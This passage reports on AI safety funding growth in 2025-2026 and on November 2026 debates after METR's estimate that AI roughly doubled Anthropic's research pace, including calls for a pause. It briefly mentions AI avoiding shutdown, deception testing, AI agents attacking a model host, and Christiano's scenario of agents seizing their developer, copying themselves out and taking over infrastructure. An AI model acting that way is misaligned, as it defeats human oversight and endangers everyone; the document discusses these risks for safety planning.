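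## 2025 and 2026: funders give more, faster and on their own initiative

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, kept increasing its spending while forecasters moved their dates later and then earlier again. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also made decisions faster and began recruiting people to start organisations it thought were missing.

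It gave two reasons for hurrying: transformative AI might arrive within a few years, and the field might soon receive many new donations and need organisations able to use the money. Either reason could justify spending more immediately, so the totals alone don't show how much of the increase was a response to short timelines.

### From $50 million to $1 billion

In early 2025 Alexander Berger, chief executive of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thought the organisation had been too slow. It had committed roughly $50 million to technical safety research in 2024. Berger blamed the slow pace on trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with earlier technical grants. He also admitted that the organisation had been slow to notice how better AI models were making this research more productive. Researchers could now look for long-predicted behaviour, such as an AI trying to avoid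 being shut down, in existing models. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to advise Good Ventures to spend significantly faster.

The first large step was a public call for technical research proposals, which closed in April 2025. Coefficient Giving planned to spend about $40 million on the proposals over five months, funding anything from computing credits to new research organisations. It gave $157 million for technical safety in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

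In that March 2026 letter, Berger said he had changed his mind about timelines. He had begun each of the previous few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and people with short timelines had predicted it much better. He expected his staff to spend much of their time creating organisations that could grow in 2027 and 2028, so he warned that giving for AI might not rise dramatically in 2026, but by the end of August it had.

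### Why other totals differ

Coefficient Giving has used the figure of $1 billion for several different totals. In 2025 it directed over $1 billion across all its causes, including malaria and farm animals. It said in a job advertisement that it expected to give around $1 billion to AI and biosecurity combined in 2026. The later figure of over $1 billion covers only technical safety, security and field-building. It excludes biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by then, and its description does not mention governance.

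One outside count of the AI grants in the public grants database came to about $400 million for 2025. The database generally omits money that Coefficient Giving advises other donors to give, and Berger had warned in early 2025 that this made it an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work. Subtracting the $351 million from the $400 million would not show how much went to governance, because the two figures sort and include grants differently.

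Totals for 2026 also depend on whether one counts multi-year grants in full or only the first year's money. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, but Epoch AI's *Support us* lists a general grant of $22.7 million for October 2026, almost exactly a third of that. Part of the $1 billion will therefore pay for work in 2027 and later, and organisations' annual budgets will grow more slowly than the headline totals.

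### Fewer approvals and larger grants

Coefficient Giving first simplified its approvals for the 2025 technical call. In spring 2026, two of its managers led a project to speed up grantmaking more widely. Coefficient Giving shortened investigations and removed steps that had caused delay, especially for grants that were clearly good enough. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

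The clearest example is the 12-day approval of the initial $10 million for the institute of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal. Under Coefficient Giving's earlier call for governance proposals, applicants could wait up to three weeks for a reply to a short expression of interest, then another three weeks to learn whether an investigation would begin.

Grants also became larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk division has ever made came in 2026. Besides the $160 million for Resolution, its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep misaligned AI systems from doing harm. They also encouraged existing grantees to ask for more money, including for computing power and salaries that could compete with those at AI companies.

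Deciding on a grant sooner adds only a little to the project's expected useful time, even if timelines are short. Suppose that transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each month, that the median wait is three years, and that a project is useful only until that AI arrives. Two more months of investigation would reduce the project's expected useful time by about 4%. With a median wait of twenty years, the reduction would be about 0.6%. In the three-year case, a two-month check is therefore worthwhile if it makes the average grant more than about 4% better.

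The stronger argument for short investigations is that they let each grantmaker handle more grants. If halving the work on each grant doubles the number that staff can make, and the money would otherwise sit unused, the funder does more good overall as long as the average grant is more than half as good as before. This would also be true if AGI were decades away, although a funder with that long to spend its money could more easily hire first and give later.

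### A team for short timelines

From early 2025, one of Coefficient Giving's goals was to prepare to act quickly if timelines proved short. It gave the job to Claire Zabel, who had run its programme for recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks. Her team finds and carries out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrived soon, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Claire Zabel*.

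Open Philanthropy's *Chief of Staff, Short Timelines Special Projects*, an advertisement for Zabel's deputy that expired in November 2025, describes a team preparing for transformative AI to arrive before most of the people who need to respond have understood how fast it is advancing. The team needed to be able to carry out large projects as quickly as possible. The deputy might send a proposal to 15 leading experts and redraft it after hearing their objections, or help decide which of two projects to start next quarter.

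Coefficient Giving was therefore hiring for this team in the same months that many forecasters were moving their dates later. The hiring looks more like a precaution against an early date than a reaction to the latest forecast. The other AI teams each cover a subject, such as technical research or governance, and hedge across a range of dates. Berger wrote that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well and supported work that seemed good in many futures.

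A project that is valuable only if AI arrives by 2028 may look mediocre to a grantmaker who weighs all dates together, but a separate team for short timelines can prepare it anyway. However, staff whose job is to prepare for short timelines have little reason to report that such projects are a poor use of money. Coefficient Giving's descriptions of the team explain its purpose but mention no finished projects, so outsiders can't yet judge how much it has achieved.

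### Recruiting founders and closing a public call

Coefficient Giving also moved towards active grantmaking, in which a funder identifies a gap, recruits a founder and helps to start the project. On 25 January 2026 it closed its public *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, saying in the closing notice that it wanted to put more staff time into finding and filling critical gaps. It still expected its total giving for AI governance to grow that year.

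Two weeks later, on 7 February, Coefficient Giving also closed its *Request for Proposals* for AI forecasting and reasoning tools, but for a different reason. Later that month, it announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund.

The governance funding call reflected a slower approach. It gave 15 years as an example of how soon AI might cause a catastrophe. The funder preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year and discouraged proposals for new organisations with broad aims. In May 2026 one of the governance grantmakers said that shorter timelines had led the team to start creating projects, because many critical gaps remained and it had received no good applications to fill them. The missing projects included a credible scorecard for AI companies and technology for verifying agreements.

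Berger gave a reason that would apply under any timeline. He said that creating an organisation takes far more work per dollar at first, but that some of Coefficient Giving's best grants had gone to groups that would not have existed without its help. He pointed to the Center for Global Development, a think tank that the donor Ed Scott helped start. He also warned against the "strategic funder" trap, in which funders think they have all the answers and treat grantees almost as subcontractors.

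Coefficient Giving could miss out on projects like the MATS fellowship, which began as a side project of students at Stanford who thought somebody should run a summer programme for software engineers. Coefficient Giving gave it $250,000 in 2019, and the first group had five fellows. EA Funds, which runs several donation funds, argues that open applications turn up projects no funder would have thought to ask for. It expects many of its best grants to be of this kind.

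Later in 2026 Coefficient Giving opened a different public call, Project Tailwind, for people willing to found ambitious AI safety organisations. *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, which has accident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. The project uses talent scouts, pitch days and a reward for anyone who refers a successful founder. Applicants can again approach the funder with their own ideas, but Coefficient Giving is not looking for researchers who want money for a single policy paper.

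### Whether a shortage of staff was holding back the money

Coefficient Giving said staff time was the main limit on its impact. When it advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, it estimated that each would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If it hired one fewer person, it said, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million, including METR, MATS and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including Alexander, for a month or two to study applicants and recommend millions of dollars in grants. Alexander argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach worked, and that the Survival and Flourishing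 Fund should stop using it if it didn't.

The team leader who had written the advertisement gave several reasons why a good group might still want money. Some groups were trying to depend less on Coefficient Giving. Others could use more money, but not as well as competing projects could. Some had only recently become able to grow, and staff could not re-examine every grantee every few months. The rest were waiting for someone to investigate them, or had already received a large grant that Alexander had not heard about. The team leader added that most of the team's new staff would develop strategy and recruit founders, which takes much more time than judging applications.

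The last two points only partly answer Alexander. They show why active grantmaking needs permanent staff, but they also confirm that some good groups were waiting because Coefficient Giving had chosen to spend its staff's time creating new ones. Temporary evaluators could probably have worked through some renewals in the meantime. As an easier remedy, one reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the other fund which of these reasons applied to each applicant.

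In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the outgoing head of the Long Term Future Fund argued that the field needed more of evaluators' time less urgently than it needed people who could notice important things that others had missed and act on them. He thought full-time grantmakers were badly placed to do this because they spent so little time running organisations or doing technical work. If he is right, hiring more grantmakers would speed up grants but not do much to improve how the money is spent.

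### Whether money moved towards governance

Governance funding rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*. If short timelines favour work that pays off quickly, they might lead funders to move money from research to government policy, but much of this growth came early. Most of those years came before short timelines became common, though 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT.

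Later years have no equally clear series of figures, but individual grants suggest that the growth continued. In 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $11.5 million over two years for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, according to Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*. That grant is more than half of the total for 2023.

Hiring suggests the same trend. In July 2026 Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the think tank Institute for Progress, became Coefficient Giving's first managing director of public policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he is responsible for American AI policy, while the existing governance team concentrates on other countries and international policy. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy* says his new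 grantmakers in Washington would each allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, so five of them would together allocate at least $100 million a year. GovAI, a grantee, also planned a larger presence in Washington, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Technical research grew at least as visibly. Coefficient Giving's spending on it more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, and two technical groups, Resolution and Redwood, account for more than $230 million of the grants it announced in 2026. The head of its governance team also helped recommend the $68 million for Epoch AI, nearly as much as Redwood's grant, though Epoch mainly produces data and analysis about AI progress. Some technical groups were also expanding into policy, so the categories overlap. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to double the group's technical team to more than 30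 people and start a governance division.

Funding grew for both technical work and governance, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that funders gave up one for the other. The best figures are for technical growth. Political conditions help explain why policy didn't get a larger share sooner. Berger called policy progress in 2024 disappointing because California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, Congress had passed nothing meaningful, and an organised lobby against regulation had appeared. A funder that expected AGI soon had reason to want new laws but also to doubt that more money would produce them.

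Money for campaigning is harder to trace. American charities face limits on lobbying that 501(c)(4)s, another type of nonprofit, can largely avoid. Some donors support campaigners directly, as Moskovitz did when he gave MIRI $10 million. The head of the Long Term Future Fund found that work close to policy and advocacy created legal complications for the charity that housed his fund, which was one reason he wanted to leave.

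### Other funders

Other funders besides Coefficient Giving also expected to give much more. The table shows public estimates from August 2026 of what the larger funders gave for AI safety in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
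| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |

These estimates are rough, and some money may be counted twice. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors. Its 2026 figure doubles the increase it reported for the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its grants include some for work on cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, focuses on misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare.

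The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, was an exception. It expected to give slightly less in 2026 than in 2025, even though Tallinn worries enough about AI to support speed limits and off-switches for it. The comparison between the two years is imperfect, because Tallinn was also putting money into Lightcone Commons, a new platform for several donors.

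The Survival and Flourishing Fund narrowed what it supported. About 86% of its $34 million for 2025 went to AI and about 7% to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). The author thought the fund had previously given more to other causes, such as preventing nuclear war, and attributed the change to advances in AI, but had not analysed earlier years in the same depth. Part of the shift came from earlier grantees, many of which had themselves turned to AI in the previous year or two.

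Lightcone Commons uses the same method as Tallinn's fund. Evaluators rank the projects, each donor decides how much to rely on each evaluator, and donors who want to support the same project share the cost. It expected to give $15 million to $25 million in its first round and to run a new one about every three months. Individuals, companies and 501(c)(4)s can all apply, so it suits campaigners better than many charitable funds do.

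The Long Term Future Fund's managers planned to distribute most of their remaining money through this platform and to existing applicants, and to give about $0.9 million to the new Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made over 820 grants worth just under $35 million in nine years. Coefficient Giving committed ten times as much in August 2026 alone. The new fund will mostly make grants below $150,000, because a first grant of about $25,000 can decide whether a project starts and large funders seldom make grants that small.

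### Short timelines or new wealth

The Transformative AI Fund bases its case for urgency on a possible surge in donations. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give away. The lower figure is about twenty times the table's total for 2026, although much of the money would go to other causes. Because organisations take time to build, Ransohoff expects the next 12 to 18 months to largely determine whether the field grows big enough in time. Her deadline depends on when the donations arrive, so it would be the same even if AGI were twenty years away.

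Coefficient Giving similarly expects a dollar that an organisation receives today to be worth more than one that arrives in two years, because the organisation can use the time to hire and plan. Its funding for other causes helps show how much this reasoning can increase giving without short timelines. In July 2026 it raised its allocation for charities recommended by GiveWell, which work mostly on health in poor countries, from $175 million to $1 billion. Its explanation, quoted by EA Funds, was mainly that it expected Good Ventures and other funders to give more in future.

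The GiveWell increase was nearly sixfold within a year, against roughly threefold for AI safety. Malaria nets are not much more urgent if AGI arrives in 2028, so expected wealth alone can produce a very large increase. The comparison is imperfect because Coefficient Giving also thought AI might transform global health, and the GiveWell increase may happen only once.

Shorter timelines were part of the background to the earlier growth, but Open Philanthropy emphasised other reasons when it decided to expand its technical grants in early 2025. It said that research had become more productive and that it had itself fallen behind. A funder that expected AGI in 2050 could have expanded its grants for the same reasons. Cook and Corlouer had already argued in 2022 that funders should usually be spending several times faster, even if their median forecast for AGI was 2050.

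Short timelines explain how Coefficient Giving works better than they explain how much it gives. New wealth isn't a reason to set up Zabel's team, and the governance grantmakers said they sought out founders because of shorter timelines. If Coefficient Giving had expected AGI in 2050 but the same surge in donations, it would probably still have made large grants and started organisations to absorb the money, but it would have had less reason to approve $10 million in 12 days.

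The two causes are also connected. AI companies' shares are worth so much partly because investors expect AI to become very capable fairly soon. If nobody had expected AGI before 2050, there would probably have been fewer newly rich donors.

### Waste, evaluation and dependence

Giving this fast makes waste more likely, and Coefficient Giving accepts some waste in order to move quickly. It says it will still reject many good proposals and cares more about impact than about moving money. One of Alexander's fellow commenters replied to the hiring appeal by pointing to Coefficient Giving's old grant to OpenAI, which looked "fairly terrible" in hindsight, and asked for a public account of what had gone wrong.

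The plan also depends on donations that may not come. An organisation that doubles its staff to prepare for them will have to shrink if they don't. Some groups are already growing fast. Kairos, which runs the SPAR training programme, had three staff in January 2026 and 12 when it announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. It aimed to have 18 by the end of the year (Kairos, 2026). With 18 staff, the grant comes to about $1.4 million a year per employee, though part of it will pay for student groups, workshops and computing.

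Kairos offered some evidence that the money would produce results quickly. It had feared that beginners would take one to three years to become useful, too long under short timelines, but now estimates five to nine months for the people it considers most promising in its programmes. It thinks the main reason is urgency, since more people are leaving university or well-paid jobs for direct work. The estimate covers perhaps a tenth of those in SPAR, and Kairos may come to see people as promising because they found work quickly. Kairos also identified about 80 former participants in full-time safety jobs, but it could not be sure how many would have found such jobs anyway.

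An adviser to major donors who had tried to assess AI safety programmes thought the general standard of evaluation was very low. He suspected that short timelines led funders to give on trust, because the stakes seemed too high to wait for proof. One organisation had reported that someone it placed in government wrote a memo on AI safety that reached the National Security Council, but the administration had ignored the memo a week earlier and done the opposite. Independent checks are still needed, though they are harder because grantmakers see private information that outsiders lack.

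Small donors also have little information to guide them. Giving What We Can, which recommends funds to the public, had hoped to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026 and approached eight potential evaluators. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that Giving What We Can will not apply its assessment of the Long Term Future Fund to the new fund, which has a different team. Longview was also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Personal ties add to the difficulty. One reader of the Long Term Future Fund's announcement expected many grants to go to friends and former colleagues of the people awarding them, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

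Dependence on Coefficient Giving appears to be falling. It supplied about three-quarters of the 2025 money in the table and expected to supply a little over half in 2026. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money Coefficient Giving raised or directed in 2024 and roughly a fifth, over $200 million, in 2025.

The new donors may not do much to protect the field from a sudden loss of money, because so much of their wealth comes from AI. A fall in the value of AI companies could shrink many of their gifts at once. Such a fall would be most likely if AI progress disappointed investors. Timelines would also lengthen then, giving slow research its best chance of finishing in time. Funders who want that research to survive would need to set money aside for it while AI shares are still high.

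## November 2026: calls to plan for the next six to twelve months

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Eight days later Nikola Jurkovic, whose earlier guide had told people to plan for AGI in three years, told them to plan for it in one. He thought most people doing non-technical work on AI safety were following plans that would produce results too late. He wanted them to try instead to get a pause in AI development, or strict limits on its pace, within six to twelve months.

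### What METR found at Anthropic

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

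The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. METR estimated that this score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR settled on "around twice" but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

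The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. The result also depends on unreleased Anthropic models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thought the internal models ruled that out.

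METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but that Anthropic's researchers described significant "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

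Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. Most of the remaining evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers, which Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence. AI improves because companies use more computing power and find better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, they have to find better methods perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.

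Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. On the simple assumption that these matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so the range of two to three times the output would take four to nine times the labour. Cotra raised her guess to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compared this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a speed-up of about 12. The two figures support each other only weakly, because hers depends on the assumption of equal importance and theirs is self-reported.

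Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

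### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts five days after METR published. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. He had also given an even chance that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace a company's best human researchers, would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027.

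They tried several methods, and most gave a date in 2027.

| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only runs of the project's own model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
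| Extend self-reported estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they depend heavily on METR's estimate and Anthropic's own figures. If 1.4 is closer to the truth than 1.9, several of these dates are too early. The model used in the first method may also be wrong, since it had given a very low probability to a speed-up this large, and discarding the runs that don't match will not necessarily fix the problem. Lifland and colleagues said they had published quickly because of the urgency and had not reached firm conclusions about why their model had failed. They thought any remaining errors were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions.

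On 16 November, Paul Christiano told Patel that there was a severe risk of AI taking over within the next 6 to 12 months. He put the risk at about 10% for the coming year, which allowed for some chance that companies would slow down. He thought it would be significantly higher if they went ahead at full speed. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

Christiano based his argument for acting early on security as well as alignment. A company that discovers midway through development that its AI is dangerous will want to stop, but if another country can steal the model or the methods behind it, stopping may only give that country the lead. He therefore wanted companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. He also thought that no single existing approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence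 under control, and that the companies were hoping AI would find a solution along the way.

In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) said the interview had added to his sense that enormous changes could come within months rather than years. He described Christiano's scenario as a much worse version of the Hugging Face incident earlier in the year, when AI agents attacked a company that hosts AI models. In the scenario, AI agents take control of the company that built them, copy themselves outside it and seize the internet's infrastructure.

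Other forecasters were less confident in these dates. Mowshowitz thought a superhuman AI researcher had somewhat less than an even chance of arriving in 2027, and worried that people were starting to expect superintelligence that year. He also thought many of these people were correcting an old mistake, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

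Toby Ord's July estimate that transformative AI was about a decade away came before METR's results, but those results don't directly answer his point that well-informed people disagree widely. They also don't explain why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled, a question Patel raised with Christiano. Perhaps AI is improving fastest at tasks that are easy to grade, while customers need help with other things.

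People who predicted early dates have recently been more accurate. In his review of the previous 18 months, Todd found that superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months generally took between six and 18 months. This is a good reason to take a warning about 2027 seriously, but if an event expected in a year took three times as long, it would happen in late 2029.

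### Jurkovic's argument for a pause within a year

On 13 November Jurkovic put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. He expected AI to automate and speed up much of AI research during 2027. People would therefore lose the chance to intervene some time before superintelligence arrived.

He then considered cases where the leading company had not solved alignment by the time its AI was rapidly improving itself. In a substantial share of those cases, he argued, the world could avoid catastrophe only if companies paused or drastically slowed development in the next 6 to 12 months. If so, non-technical groups could do the most good by making a pause more likely in that time. Most were doing something else, so he thought they should change course.

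On Jurkovic's dates, how soon a project pays off matters a great deal, though perhaps less than his conclusion suggests. Suppose again that AI is equally likely to arrive in any month if it hasn't already, and that the median wait is 15 months. A six-month project then has a 76% chance of finishing before AI arrives, a one-year project 57% and a two-year project 33%. A two-year project would need to be 2.3 times as valuable as a six-month one to deserve the same effort. If the danger is concentrated in late 2027 and 2028, as Jurkovic expects, the two-year project does even worse.

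A quick campaign with little chance of success can fall well short of that standard. A group that spends two years building trust with legislators might accomplish more than twice as much as one that spends six months asking strangers for a pause. Jurkovic's case therefore depends on at least one realistic way to get a pause in the time available, and he proposed three.

### Persuading the companies

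Jurkovic's first proposal was to persuade AI companies to pause or slow down without waiting for governments. This may be the fastest option, because a company can stop a training run without a new law.

The companies had already accepted some of the argument. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to improve their models more slowly, and other major developers supported him, according to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Amodei also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea.

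But Amodei published his essay while METR was at Anthropic measuring how fast the company was accelerating, and by late October METR had found no sign that anything was slowing it down. Chan and Huamani reported that Anthropic was also preparing what could be the largest stock-market listing ever. A chief executive who wants everyone to slow down may still refuse to go first. The companies' leaders already said they agreed about the danger, so advocates would need to change the companies' commitments to one another.

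### A law or an order in California

The second proposal was to get California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, to pass a law or issue an executive order that would force AI development to pause or slow down. Jurkovic counted the equivalent of only 15 full-time people working on AI safety legislation there. Adding ten people would increase that number by two-thirds but would hardly affect a field of several thousand.

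Moses, who was already somewhat involved in state politics, looked into the idea after reading Jurkovic's post and wrote *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). California law already required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Two newer laws dealt with auditors, but neither required companies to be audited, and one would not set up its register of auditors until 2029.

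New California laws usually take effect the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would normally come into force after Jurkovic's deadline. Legislators can make a law take effect immediately, but only with a two-thirds vote. Moses listed three other options: attaching the measure to the budget, issuing an executive order and using emergency powers. The federal government, which had set up a task force against state AI laws, would probably also challenge any binding rule.

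In an executive order on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and recommend what to do about mandatory outside checks, auditors inside companies, kill switches and wider reporting of incidents. His successor takes office in January 2027. In September, neither main candidate would commit to Newsom's guidelines, though both said AI safety was important, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). A group that spent November persuading Newsom's staff might have to start again with the new governor's staff in January.

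### Washington after a larger incident

Jurkovic recommended federal lobbying only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack occurred within six months. He thought people should then press Congress or the Trump administration to respond with a pause or strict pacing. He evidently saw little chance of getting either from Washington otherwise.

Groups need to start work before such an incident happens. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (2026), the forum user ethanelasky argued that somebody should have an ambitious bill ready, because Congress can pass very large measures quickly in a crisis, as it did with the PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001 and the CARES Act after COVID-19 arrived. Several proposals already existed, including MIRI's draft treaty for a worldwide halt, but their supporters disagreed about whether to ask for a pause or a slower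 pace.

Of the bills before Congress or in draft, only the superintelligence ban from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar came close to what Jurkovic wanted. Another bill would override state AI laws, so the success of AI legislation in California could depend on stopping it.

Details in the milder bills could also affect the technical work that Jurkovic recommended. Some of these bills would create government-licensed evaluators, and according to ethanelasky, people involved in drafting had suggested rules that might exclude METR and Apollo Research. Different versions would require evaluators to be for-profit companies, to wait before hiring people who had left AI companies, or to refuse money from funders connected to those companies. The last two rules are meant to protect independence, but they could exclude most of the people with enough experience to do the job.

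In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thought people in AI safety worried far too much about getting regulation exactly right. She argued that stopping dangerous AI too late would be enormously worse than stopping AI too much. She thought a badly designed rule would often just slow development, and she saw little risk that a world that stopped AI development would never resume it. Her argument works well for rules that burden AI companies, but less well for a rule that keeps out the best evaluators, which could leave development just as fast and make the danger harder to see.

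### What technical groups should do

Jurkovic also wanted many technical researchers to work towards a pause. Those outside the companies would measure AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide up their computing power, because nobody can enforce a limit on the pace of development without a way to measure it. Other outside researchers would work inside the companies to investigate incidents, misaligned behaviour and abilities that a model may be hiding, since evidence of danger could persuade people to accept a pause.

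He asked company employees to give these researchers as much access and staff time as they needed. He still wanted some people to work directly on alignment and control in case no pause came, particularly for the first AI systems that do research on their own. That work included persuading companies to give up some speed or computing power for safety, for instance by keeping models' written reasoning readable.

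METR's work at Anthropic is an example of what he had in mind. It started in August and had changed leading forecasts by mid-November, which shows how quickly such research can have an effect. The work also shows the limits of depending on a company's permission, since Anthropic decided which evidence the public could see.

### Preparing for more than one outcome

Mowshowitz argued that a plan is bad if it assumes the decisive events will come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. He included the second condition because small differences in how fast AI accelerates can produce large differences in when those events happen.

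Jurkovic's proposals do fairly well on the first part and unevenly on the second. A law that lets California shut down dangerous models would still be useful in 2032, and so would better ways to measure AI progress. A campaign that tells the public to expect superintelligence by early 2028 could lose its audience if superintelligence didn't arrive by then. An organisation that had dismissed its researchers to pay for the campaign would then have neither researchers nor an audience.

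Single projects don't always have to pass both parts of the test. A group that can act only in 2027 may be worth funding if others are preparing for later dates. Coefficient Giving divides its work in a similar way, with one team for short timelines while its other AI teams hedge. The test is harder to pass when a field moves all at once, as it would if most non-technical groups followed Jurkovic's advice.

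Scott Alexander had already objected to relying entirely on a halt. In *Against SURA*, published on 31 October, he defended preparing for a race that nobody manages to stop. METR's results, which came out later, can support either side of the argument. They make a halt more urgent, but they also make an unstopped race more likely because there is less time to achieve a halt.

People who agree about the dates can still choose differently if they disagree about how much difference their own work would make. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a pause, that a pause would certainly prevent disaster, and that without one the chance of avoiding disaster is 20%. If a group could raise the chance of a pause to 10%, it would increase the overall chance of avoiding disaster by four percentage points. If the same effort could instead raise the chance of avoiding disaster without a pause to 25%, the overall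 increase would be 4.75 points. Someone like Yudkowsky, who thinks that almost nothing can make an unstopped race safe, will always choose the pause.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), Connor Williams argued that humanists should take over leadership of the effort because the effective altruism movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI.

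Much of the field's expected new money does come from people who became rich through AI, and who would lose some of their wealth if a pause lowered the value of their shares. But donors do not always act on that interest, as Moskovitz's gift to MIRI shows. Close ties to AI companies also help with Jurkovic's first proposal, because a company is more likely to listen to people it knows, and METR could not have done its study without Anthropic's cooperation. Williams's objection is stronger against public campaigns, because voters and legislators may reasonably ask who funds them.

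### First actions by early December

The state agencies' recommendations reached Newsom's office on 18 November. According to *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence*, by the forum user Ben AI Safety (2026), they included limits on AI improving itself, a way to shut down dangerous models, and auditors inside companies. These were still proposals, and most of the preparation for them was done before METR's results and Jurkovic's post.

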